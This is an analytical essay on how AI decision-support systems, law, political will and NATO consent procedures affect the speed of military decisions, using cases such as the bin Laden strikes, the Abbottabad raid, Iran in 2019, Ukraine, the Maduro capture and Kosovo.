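The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the main treaty rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts similar core duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

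"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law takes lack of time into account. A patrol under fire does not have to wait for a new satellite image. Planners who have had a building on a list for years can hardly claim they lacked time, and Human Rights Watch made essentially this argument about the school in Minab. The claim is also weaker when the attacker's own timetable caused the hurry.

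AI can make the duty to verify targets more demanding. If software can compare a target with public maps in a few seconds, a commander will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible. Faster analysis could therefore oblige armed forces to verify more in the same amount of time, as well as allowing them to attack sooner.

An urgent target can also affect proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a launcher minutes before it fires at a city offers a greater advantage than destroying an empty one. But a commander's wish to maintain the tempo does not increase the advantage of hitting a particular house. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, and a confidence score from an AI-DSS is only one piece of that information.

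The crew's duty to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful also binds anyone at headquarters who can call it off. If headquarters approves a strike six hours before the bomb is dropped, someone must keep watching the target for changes and be able to reach the crew. Quick approval can shorten the period in which a family might arrive unnoticed, but only if staff also make their last check of the target shortly before the strike.

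### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems but does not cover AI-DSS. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the policy does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

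An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) falls outside the rules on autonomous weapons because it gives its output to a person and does not fire weapons itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call the assumption behind this exemption flawed in *AI Decision Support Systems*. By the time an officer sees a ranked list, the software has already selected which evidence to combine and which options to show, and under time pressure the officer can do little to check either choice.

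The boundary is also odd in practice. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them by priority. A program that ranks five targets on a missile battery's screen can therefore come under the policy, while one that ranks 1,000 for a headquarters does not. The headquarters must still obey the laws of war, its rules of engagement and the Pentagon's general AI policies, so the gap concerns specific rules for design, testing and review.

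Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to make one named person accountable for each attack in which AI helped to choose the target. They also propose a legal review of every AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare", records that let others reconstruct its output, and a careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. The legal review and the records would add little delay to an individual attack, because much of the work happens beforehand or automatically. Reviewing every target at every stage would use up part of the time the software saves, and the value of these reviews would depend on how well people check machine output under pressure.

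On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or will extend the policy to decision support. CSIS would treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring much of an AI-DSS within the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update. A broad definition would close the gap but might also subject ordinary mapping and logistics tools to weapons review, so a test based on whether software nominates or ranks targets would probably work better.

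### A supplier's terms of use

Companies that supply AI models also set conditions on their use. In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and officials treated it as a military supply-chain risk.

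Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, see the dispute as a threat to a state's control over its own decisions. A supplier is outside the chain of command, but it can restrict what a model will do, change the model in an update, or withdraw it from headquarters that rely on it. Wei and Shu recommend that armed forces keep the approval rules, records and final authorisation in software they own, and make every commercial model replaceable. Their argument is conceptual and they did not test such a system, but being able to switch models would also help when one fails.

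Anthropic's terms further limit the use of force but do not amount to an authority. An officer with target engagement authority examines a particular case, approves or refuses the attack, and is accountable for the result. Anthropic saw no target files and could not approve attacks. Its terms were more like the categories that the North Atlantic Council settles in advance, except that no government had set them. Where a term applies, the military loses the use of a tool but can still legally attack by other means.

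The military reportedly used Claude in Maven to help choose and rank targets in Iran during the dispute, with a person still approving each attack. The disputed conditions did not prevent this because a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons, like Directive 3000.09, does not restrict decision support that leaves the final decision to a person.

Decisions would be delayed mainly if a model refused a task or was withdrawn in the middle of an operation. Staff without a replacement would then have to process target files by hand. The Pentagon therefore has reason to want limits on the use of models settled before a war. Critics of its policy also have reason to worry, because "any lawful use" leaves the restrictions to the law and to the Pentagon's own rules, which a new administration can rewrite. Summers urges allied governments to agree which judgements should remain human before they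 fully integrate these systems. Legislation would be harder to change than a contract or a directive, and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

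## Political leaders and the decision to act or wait

On 25 June 1999 Samuel Berger, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, called a few senior officials to his office to discuss whether to attack Osama bin Laden's facilities in Afghanistan. Berger wrote on the meeting paper that seven to eleven families lived at one of them, Tarnak Farms, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties. He wrote that an attack might have a "slight impact" on bin Laden and added, "if he responds, we're blamed". The notes appear in the 9/11 Commission's report.

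The officials knew where the compound was, and the president could authorise a strike, but Berger worried about what would happen afterwards. Leaders also have to consider the law, public support, relations with allies and the consequences of hitting the wrong people. When Clinton agreed in December 1998 to let the CIA's Afghan allies kill bin Laden if they could not capture him, Attorney General Janet Reno raised no legal objection, but she warned of retaliation against American officials. General Anthony Zinni, who led CENTCOM, thought it was easy to order a strike from Washington and walk away, but "we had to live there," he told the commission.

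### Warnings that leaders hear and dismiss

A government can receive an accurate warning and still fail to act on it, which specialists call the warning-response problem. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He blames the major failures mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts who missed something. He also thinks analysis and decision influence each other, because what leaders are prepared to do affects what they ask and which answers they believe.

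Leaders have some reason to be sceptical of warnings, since most are false alarms. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". His forecasts were about 96% accurate, but they missed both world wars. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a warning system is good, whether it consists of people or software.

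False alarms also make the next warning harder to believe. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts writes that David Elazar, the chief of staff, could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October because he had been wrong in May. A correct warning can look like a false alarm if the attacker realises that surprise is lost and cancels the plan. Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings attract little notice because people can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

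Betts describes never having time to read all the relevant intelligence, even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff. An AI-DSS could help by summarising it. But giving leaders more direct access to new data could help or harm. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. Before the October 1973 war, officials made the opposite error, disregarding fresh warning signs because of finished assessments that war was unlikely.

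### Three chances to strike bin Laden

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, Clinton ordered a strike on bin Laden with about 60 Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to *Testimony of Samuel L. Berger* (2004), they missed him by a matter of hours. The navy then kept ships in the Arabian Sea that could fire within a few hours of receiving target data.

*Staff Statement 6*, an interim report by the commission's investigators, explains that officials had to authorise the strike, crews had to prepare the missiles, and the missiles had to reach the target. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, and Kandahar is some 700 kilometres from the coast, so the flight took only about an hour. But the target had to stay in the same place from the sighting until the missiles arrived.

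On 20 December 1998, intelligence placed bin Laden overnight in a house that was part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, a CIA officer in the field, advised, "Hit him tonight—we may not get another chance." Clinton's senior advisers held an urgent teleconference. Zinni predicted well over 200 people killed or wounded and feared damage to a mosque, while an intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated half as many casualties and no damage to the mosque. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, later wrote that the advisers had thought the intelligence only half reliable. Nobody had seen bin Laden for a few hours, and the advisers recommended against a strike.

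If the source had a 50% chance of being right, and bin Laden had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of staying until the missiles arrived, the chance of hitting him was 35%. Later intelligence indicated that he had left his room unexpectedly and that the missiles would have missed him.

The next chance came in February 1999 at a desert hunting camp, where few bystanders were at risk. The military began preparing on 8 February. The next day, imagery and other technical intelligence confirmed the main camp's location, but not exactly where bin Laden was staying. This intelligence also showed an official United Arab Emirates aircraft nearby. The CIA's Afghan sources expected him to visit the main camp until midmorning on 11 February. Officials worried that a strike might kill an Emirati prince, and Clarke thought the intelligence was dubious, although Schroen considered it very reliable. By 12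 February bin Laden had gone.

In May 1999 sources reported on Osama bin Laden's location in and around Kandahar over five days and nights. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit complained that the government had passed up three chances to strike him in 36 hours. Accounts differ about why. The 9/11 Commission's final report describes very detailed reporting from several sources, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, remembered that there was only one source, which was uncorroborated. A military officer recalled hearing that Tenet rated the intelligence 50-50. Tenet's deputy, who attended the crucial meeting in his place, remembered presenting it favourably. American aircraft had also just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence, which may have made officials more cautious.

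Lack of trust contributed to all three refusals, but leaders needed more trust because the missiles were slow. In September 2000 the government began flying the Predator drone over Afghanistan, partly to shorten the time between sighting and striking. It twice filmed a tall man in white at Tarnak Farms, and analysts judged that he was probably bin Laden. But Berger had already written that he would want "more than verified location", according to the 9/11 Commission. He also wanted a pattern of movements suggesting that bin Laden would stay put.

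Berger's request was reasonable when the drone carried no weapon and the missiles needed hours to reach their target, though it could look like an excuse. It would have been much harder to justify with an armed drone overhead, and the United States first used one in Afghanistan in October 2001. Software that predicted bin Laden's movements from months of sightings would have met Berger's request better than software that recognised him faster.

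US leaders' unwillingness to act was clearest when the decision was whether to send troops. In late 1999 the CIA estimated that special operations forces had a 95% chance of capturing bin Laden if they were sent, but less than a 5% chance of being sent. The 95% estimate was probably too optimistic, since General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told Clinton that a raid would probably fail without intelligence on bin Laden's location.

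### Eight months from Abbottabad to the raid

In August 2010 the CIA traced one of Osama bin Laden's couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama ordered a raid on 29 April 2011, about eight months later. Analysts never obtained a clear photograph of bin Laden there. Their estimates of the chance that he was inside ranged from about 40% to 95%, and Obama treated the odds as 50-50.

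Obama first discussed military options with his advisers on 14 March, 46 days before he ordered the raid. Bombing the compound would have killed the women and children inside and might have left no proof of who had died. A raid could identify the dead at once, but it would endanger the troops and violate Pakistan's sovereignty. The assault team rehearsed on a replica, and Obama asked for more helicopters in case the troops had to fight their way out. Vice President Joe Biden advised against going ahead. Discover's *Bin Laden Tick Tock* quotes a commentator who thought choosing a raid over bombing was right militarily but "a real roll of the dice politically". Weather delayed the raid by a day, to 1 May Washington time.

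Lack of trust was the main cause of the delay, followed by the time needed to prepare the force. But Obama acted without certainty, on roughly the same odds that Tenet reportedly gave in May 1999. This time, bin Laden was living at a fixed address, the troops could check who he was before firing, and the September 11 attacks had changed the political consequences of letting him escape. The raid required less confidence than a missile strike because troops could correct more of the possible errors on the spot.

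### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

Early on 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites for that night, then called them off, by his account ten minutes before the attack. He wrote on Twitter that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had told him 150, and that this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

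The forces were ready and Trump had the authority to attack, so the reversal came from a change in his willingness to act. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, strongly opposed the reversal and later wrote that the estimate of 150 deaths had come from government lawyers rather than the military's planners. If Trump had received a casualty estimate earlier, he might have refused the attack that morning, or he might have overlooked the number in a longer briefing. In either case, he would still have had to judge how many deaths the loss of a drone justified.

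### The warnings about Ukraine

American intelligence leaders told President Biden in October 2021 that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. Biden sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow in early November, and his administration shared the findings with allies. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, about four months after the briefing.

Britain accepted the warning and began sending anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January. French and German officials were more doubtful, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would be too costly for Russia and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

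Here some leaders did not trust the intelligence about Vladimir Putin's intentions. Everyone could see the troops in satellite images, so software that counted tanks faster would not have settled whether he would invade. The French correctly judged that the war would do Russia great harm, but wrongly assumed that Putin had reached the same conclusion. The Americans were right about the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

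Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, held back for a different reason. He told The Washington Post in August 2022 that public warnings would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. He began calling up reservists only two days before the invasion. Some of this delay was a matter of political will in the strict sense, because he did not want to impose the costs of preparing openly. Biden believed the warning and had forces available, but on 8 December 2021 he ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine because he wanted to avoid a war with Russia.

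### When Trump approved the capture of Maduro

American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas early on 3 January 2026. The CIA had placed a small team in the country in August to follow his movements, and an aircraft carrier had arrived in the region in November. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that by early December the military had enough intelligence to carry out the operation when ordered, according to Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026).

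Reports differ on when Trump approved the raid to capture Maduro. Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues (2026) say in *Inside the operation* that he approved it in the days before Christmas. A Reuters account in The Fiji Times, *How the US captured Venezuelan President Maduro*, puts the approval four days before the raid. The Independent's *US military tried several times to extract Maduro* relays a report that weather hampered attempts on Christmas Day and New Year's Day. An attempt on Christmas Day implies earlier approval, so the date before Christmas is more likely. The four days may refer to the last wait for clear skies.

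According to The Boston Globe's *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026), Trump left the exact timing to the military, which waited for weather that would let helicopters fly low into Caracas and for a chance to limit civilian harm and keep the element of surprise. His decision to strike Nigeria on Christmas Day also disrupted the schedule. The final order came at 10.46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January, and the helicopters reached Maduro's compound two and a quarter hours later.

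Trump first approved the operation two or three weeks after the intelligence was adequate, mainly because political leaders were not yet willing to act. Some White House officials still hoped that Maduro would step down, and Trump had worried about getting drawn into a long war. After the approval, the force waited about ten days for suitable conditions. Faster analysis would not have shortened either delay, although it might have helped between August and early December.

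Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's software, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, but could not verify it. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that a court ruling later confirmed Claude's involvement, though its function remains undisclosed. *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, credited the agency's cyber operations with a "flawless intelligence picture". None of these reports establishes how much time AI saved.

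Trump himself may have consulted another model, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, before the operation. Lrytas' *D. Trumpui operaciją Venesueloje padėjo suorganizuoti dirbtinis intelektas* (2026) attributes this claim to Time magazine. Chen (2026), in *Trump Used Grok on Maduro Before US Capture Operation*, says Trump used it in December and was impressed by its prediction that Venezuelans would celebrate. It is unclear whether he saw it before he approved the operation. Chen says later reports confirmed the prediction, but Liptak and colleagues describe deserted streets the next morning and people unsure how to react. Even an accurate forecast of celebrations would have given little indication of who would govern Venezuela, a subject on which Trump offered few details after the raid.

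Morales (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro Allegedly Dismissed Warning of U.S. Operation to Capture Him*, relays a report that Maduro, too, had a warning: his defence minister told him on 28 December that the Americans were coming for him, and he disregarded it.

| Case | Time from usable intelligence | Main cause of delay or refusal | What faster analysis could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandahar, December 1998 | Refused within hours | Trust, and fear of civilian deaths | Little, because the source was in doubt |
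| Desert camp, February 1999 | About four days, until he left | Trust, and unwillingness to risk killing Emiratis | Perhaps a better location |
| Kandahar, May 1999 | Chances over five days, all refused | Trust, though witnesses disagree | Perhaps a forecast of his movements |
| Abbottabad, 2010–11 | Eight months | Trust, then forces | Perhaps part of the surveillance |
| Iran, June 2019 | Called off within a day | Will | An earlier casualty estimate |
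| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Four months | Trust in Paris and Berlin, will in Kyiv and Washington | Little, because the dispute was about intentions |
| Caracas, 2025–26 | About a month | Will, then weather | Little after early December |

The people with the authority to act were already involved in each of these cases, so a lack of authority was not the main cause in any of them. Officials did disagree about whether the CIA had the authority to kill bin Laden outside an attempt to capture him, but the agency's Afghan allies never attacked him in 1999, so nobody tested that limit.

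### An AI adviser in a Taiwan crisis

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, held a discussion of an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports that the experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. The assistant gave them another source of advice to assess before they could trust it, and checking its output would have taken time.

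AI could slow leaders down in other ways. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to establish whether such a video was real while the public demanded a response, and proof that it was false might come too late to calm the public. Chivvis and Kavanagh see some benefit in a slower process if the AI assistant challenges assumptions or raises options that the group has missed. But they warn that people may defer to it, and one expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

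The workshop shows which questions informed people ask, but it did not measure time. Nobody ran the same crisis without the assistant for comparison, and the participants had never used it before. A cabinet that had relied on a system for a year might ask far fewer questions. The reports about Grok also describe a leader who was impressed by an answer, and they do not mention anyone examining how the chatbot had reached it.

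### Whether ready-made options push leaders to act

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues nearly the opposite, that AI can speed up commitment and "compress opportunities for political intervention" by filtering information and putting options in sequence. A president might find it hard to reject a finished plan with a high confidence score when the target is about to leave. Annett offers no data for this.

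Earlier cases partly test the claim. In December 1998 the missiles were ready, and Schroen warned that there might be no other chance, but Clinton's advisers decided against launching them. They let two more opportunities pass within five months. Trump stopped the 2019 strike at the last moment. A prepared option and a brief opportunity therefore do not force a leader to act. Delay can also weaken the case for acting. After the USS Cole was bombed in October 2000, killing 17 sailors, Clinton's officials wanted firm proof of who was responsible. By the time the next administration had its team in place, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz considered the incident "stale".

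In each of these cases, somebody raised a specific doubt about the source or the expected deaths. A polished recommendation might make such doubts easier to miss, and these cases cannot rule that out. A decision can also depend on which options leaders never see. Cruise missiles became the "default option" against bin Laden after officials had rejected the alternatives, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had given Clinton's senior advisers a plan for keeping special forces in the region long enough to find him. Software could show advisers such a plan, or rank it so low that they never read it.

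Forces already in place probably put more pressure on leaders to act than a list of options does. By January 2026 the United States had more than 15,000 military personnel around the Caribbean, and analysts were saying that it would act and only the timing was uncertain. Keeping them there cost money, and withdrawing them would have looked like a retreat. Testing Annett's claim properly would require presenting comparable groups of officials with the same crisis, varying the AI advice and the deadline separately, and recording how often each group chose force.

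### Hesitation and hindsight

People usually know the outcome when they accuse a leader of lacking political will. The refusal to strike bin Laden in December 1998 looks prudent because he had moved, although a senior officer on the Joint Staff still thought the United States should have taken the shot. The refusal in May 1999 looks terrible because of September 11. If the tall man in Abbottabad had been someone else, the decision to raid on the same 50-50 odds might now seem reckless.

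The result of Trump's 2019 decision not to strike Iran is still hard to judge. He may have avoided a war or only postponed one, since the United States attacked Iran in 2026 and nobody can know what a strike in 2019 would have led to.

It is better to judge hesitation by what leaders knew and asked for at the time. Berger's request for a pattern of movements was specific, and analysts could have tried to meet it. A leader who says only that the intelligence is not good enough gives analysts nothing to look for. Witnesses later disagreed about how many sources there had been in May 1999 and who had doubted them. A short note written that night with the estimated odds, the reason for waiting and the evidence that would change the decision would have answered most of the commission's questions.

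## Alliance consent and the movement of forces

Clinton, Obama and Trump could each decide alone whether American forces attacked, but NATO's decisions need the consent of all 32 member governments, which also own nearly all of its troops, aircraft and ammunition. Even with sound intelligence and a capable commander, the alliance can therefore take days to order a brigade to move, and the brigade then has to cross Europe.

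### From a warning to an order

A warning usually starts with a national intelligence agency, because NATO has few surveillance aircraft of its own. The agency first decides what its allies may see. Lin-Greenberg (2020) explains in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that states often share only finished reports and leave out technical details that could expose their sources. They also worry about how an ally will use the material. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence meant for the fight against the Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

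NATO divides what follows a warning into six phases. The North Atlantic Council can dismiss the warning, ask for closer monitoring, consider diplomatic and precautionary steps, or order a full assessment. In an assessment, committees study the crisis while SACEUR, NATO's supreme commander, works out possible responses. The Council chooses one and issues an "initiating directive", which permits only detailed planning. SACEUR then writes an operations plan, which goes to the members' defence chiefs for endorsement and to the Council for approval. The Council must issue a further order, the "execution directive", before forces can deploy. The last two phases cover running the operation and ending it.

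The Council therefore decides at least four times before anyone deploys. The phases can overlap, and governments can do some of the work in peacetime. In 2023 they approved regional plans for defending Europe, so SACEUR would already have plans to work from if Russia attacked.

The Council decides without voting. Its chair often circulates a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless one or more governments object by then. This lets a reluctant government accept a decision without praising it in public.

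Consent can also come with a condition. On 12 September 2001 the Council agreed that the previous day's attacks on the United States would fall under Article 5, the alliance's mutual defence clause, if they had come from abroad. NATO did not have proof of that until 2 October, and only then treated the clause as applying. Even when it applies, Article 5 lets each member decide what help to give.

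### What the supreme commander may do without asking

SACEUR commands NATO's operations but has to request forces from member countries, with the Council's authorisation. Since June 2015 the commander has also been able to "alert, stage and prepare" troops while governments are still deciding, a change Stoltenberg (2015) announced in *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*. Stars and Stripes reported that even staging troops had previously required a cumbersome approval, and estimated that the change could save a couple of days in a sudden crisis. It also quoted an analyst, Eyal, who thought the new powers would be meaningless without quicker political decisions.

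Each allied government decides whether its own troops will deploy and what they may do, and it keeps this control once they are in the field. In June 1999 General Wesley Clark, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo before Russian reinforcements could land. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British officer under him, refused, and the British government backed Jackson.

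NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) is by tradition an American who also commands US forces in Europe, so Washington can order the same general to move American troops while the North Atlantic Council is still debating. This option depends on Washington's willingness to act, and the Belfer Center advises European governments to plan for a Baltic crisis in which American help comes late, only in part or not at all.

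NATO has faced shrinking decision times before. Lin-Greenberg writes that until 1978, analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the leaders' decision time to four. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more alert exercises. Better sensors alone would not have restored the lost days, because the Warsaw Pact needed less time to prepare.

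### Emergency powers in ten countries

After the Council has agreed, national law still determines how soon troops can leave their barracks or cross a neighbour's territory. *Annual Battle Readiness on the Eastern Flank*, written by Filkászová, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) for the Central European research institute GLOBSEC, compares how quickly ten countries could authorise military movements, let allied troops through their territory and support them there.

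| Rating | Countries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Finland, Estonia, Poland | The government can act first, and parliament cannot block the early steps |
| Yellow | Lithuania, Latvia, Czechia | Ministries must coordinate or confirm, or the cabinet must approve each case |
| Yellow to red | Romania | Some major decisions need parliament's approval |
| Red | Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria | Contested decrees, several steps in sequence, or a vote in parliament |

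Finland's preparedness laws let the government use extraordinary powers as soon as a threat reaches a defined threshold, and parliament reviews most of this afterwards. Allied forces can then move and operate with little further political approval. Estonia's emergency law also has triggers that let the government authorise military movements and give them priority on roads and railways, without one approval waiting for another. In Bulgaria, by contrast, parliament must approve allied deployments, which could take a long time if an election has just left the country with a caretaker government.

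The ratings are judgements about laws and institutions, and the researchers did not time any decisions to produce them. Tomas Nagy, one of the researchers, told Breaking Defense that the need to decide "within hours, not days" was the study's core assumption. Filkászová and colleagues say that the index leaves out political intent, yet one of its five criteria is "political polarisation / will", and Hungary's red rating rests partly on its government's stress on autonomy. Poland is rated green, although Lithuania raised a concern in March 2024 that Polish law might prevent Poland from sending help quickly. Filkászová and colleagues report that Polish officials could not fully resolve this concern.

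Finland's and Estonia's arrangements show how a democracy can act fast without abolishing parliamentary control. Legislators debate the powers and their triggers in peacetime, when they have months to do so. But a real crisis may not resemble the one they imagined. A suspicious port strike might not meet any of the thresholds, and a false report of an attack might meet one. Parliament can later order a brigade home but cannot undo a shot already fired, so the case for acting before parliamentary review is much stronger for moving forces than for using force.

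### Moving a brigade

Troops need permission to cross each border. In 2025 the European Union's Court of Auditors reported that one member state required 45 days' notice. Later that year the European Commission proposed a three-day limit for granting permission, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Software can fill in and send the forms quickly, but only that government could change its 45-day rule.

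Weight can also delay movement. A modern German or American tank weighs more than 60 tonnes, and well over 100 with its transporter, while most European countries limit ordinary lorries to about 40. Planners have to find a route where every bridge can carry the load, and a detour around one weak bridge may add a day.

Railways carry heavy loads more easily, but most lines in the Baltic states use the Russian gauge of 1,520 mm instead of the 1,435 mm usual in Western Europe. Crews must therefore transfer tanks from one train to another on the way to Latvia or Estonia. Rail Baltica, a new 870-kilometre line, is supposed to end these transfers. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Clear divide’ in military readiness for countries on NATO’s eastern flank* (2026), it will cost more than €15 billion, and the Latvian part may not be ready until about 2035, five years late.

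Ammunition needs separate approval. Hodges notes in his CEPA essay that taking Patriot interceptors out of a depot is a sensitive, high-level decision. Without them, a Patriot battery can track a missile but cannot stop it. GLOBSEC found that several eastern countries also lack the ammunition, repair shops and medical support to keep fighting after the first phase of a war.

Readiness times can understate how long forces take to arrive, because they usually cover getting a unit ready to leave and exclude the journey. Under the force plan that NATO adopted in 2022, members should have well over 100,000 troops ready within ten days and about 200,000 more within 30. *Rebalancing NATO's Command* (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026) cites a reported goal of 100 brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft and 250 warships and submarines at high readiness. It also describes the headquarters in Ulm, Germany, that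 NATO set up after 2018 to organise movement and supply across Europe. That headquarters can plan rail transport but does not own the trains.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assessment takes two days, the Council three and national approvals two. The brigade then needs five days to prepare. It fills 40 trains, and the yard where crews change gauge can handle four a day, so transport takes ten days. The whole sequence takes 22 days.

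| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 22 days |
| AI makes the assessment almost instant | 20 days |
| SACEUR prepares the brigade while governments decide | 17 days |
| A second yard doubles the number of trains | 17 days |
| Early preparation and the second yard together | 12 days |

An AI-DSS might also help with the later stages by finding a better timetable or a route with strong enough bridges. It would need up-to-date data on bridges and wagons, much of which belongs to civilian companies and several governments. Keeping troops near the border avoids much of the journey. Germany is basing a brigade in Lithuania for this reason, and Canada leads another in Latvia.

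### Moving before anyone is certain

A brigade that needs three weeks to arrive has to leave long before an attack is certain. Leaders therefore order the move based on how likely an attack is, knowing they can still stop the trains carrying it.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it 50 units, and moving a brigade costs 1 unit. If the brigade's arrival halves the chance of attack, it reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units, so the move is worth making even though there was a 90% chance that no attack was coming. But if the move frightens the other side and raises the chance of attack to 12%, it adds 1 unit of expected loss on top of the cost of moving the brigade. Whether to move the brigade therefore depends on how the other government will interpret it. Analysts can count that government's tanks in satellite images, but the images give much weaker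 evidence of what it fears.

The United States sent about 3,000 more troops to Poland, Germany and Romania in early February 2022, some three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. NATO activated its 40,000-strong Response Force only after the invasion. Northeastern University's *What is NATO's Response Force, and why is it being activated?* describes the aim as drawing a red line at the border between Ukraine and the alliance. The troops did not protect Ukraine, which was outside that line. Russia did not attack a NATO member, but nobody can tell whether the troops deterred it or whether it ever intended to attack one.

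Reversing a deployment also has drawbacks. Units wear out vehicles and miss training, and a withdrawal may look like a retreat. Leaders can reduce these problems by calling an early move an exercise and giving it an end date. However, Russia also described its build-up around Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in 2022, so the label is unlikely to reassure anyone who remembers that.

### Target approval over Kosovo

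On 30 January 1999, the North Atlantic Council authorised NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes against Yugoslavia. He did so on 23 March, and bombing began the next day. The member governments had agreed in principle seven weeks earlier, which removed one delay when Solana gave the order.

NATO members had not settled the full list of targets when they began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999. Many leaders expected Yugoslavia to give in within days, and when it did not, the list grew from 169 targets to more than 970. Routine military targets needed little political attention, but sensitive ones, such as bridges, power stations and government buildings in Belgrade, went to the American, British and French governments for review. Other allied governments could object to attacks by their aircraft or from their bases. France refused a number of targets, and President Jacques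 Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, thought the gradual approach sacrificed the shock of a heavy first strike.

The alliance also needed consent from members that could contribute little to the bombing. Lin-Greenberg writes that many members had few precision weapons or little training in using them, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. Short could reasonably resent objections from governments that were risking fewer crews. But those governments supplied airfields and political support, and most of the strike aircraft flew from Italy. A faster procedure would not have been worth losing the Italian bases.

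The Americans kept some missions, including those of their stealth aircraft, in a separate national channel. On 7 May a B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy, killing three people, because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency. Allied reviewers had less chance to question that target, though they might well have accepted the same address. Faster software would have helped Short's staff prepare files in 1999, but the same few officials in Paris and London would have received more of them.

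### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Polish fighters and Dutch F-35s pursued them, and the Dutch aircraft, under NATO command, shot down several, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026). The North Atlantic Council did not have to meet first. Air defence crews work under standing arrangements because a drone would reach its target before 32 ambassadors could meet.

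The changes that followed took much longer.

| Decision | Time after the drones |
|---|---|
| Shooting down drones over Poland | The same night |
| Council consultation at Poland's request | The same day |
| Eastern Sentry, which sent more air defences east | Two days |
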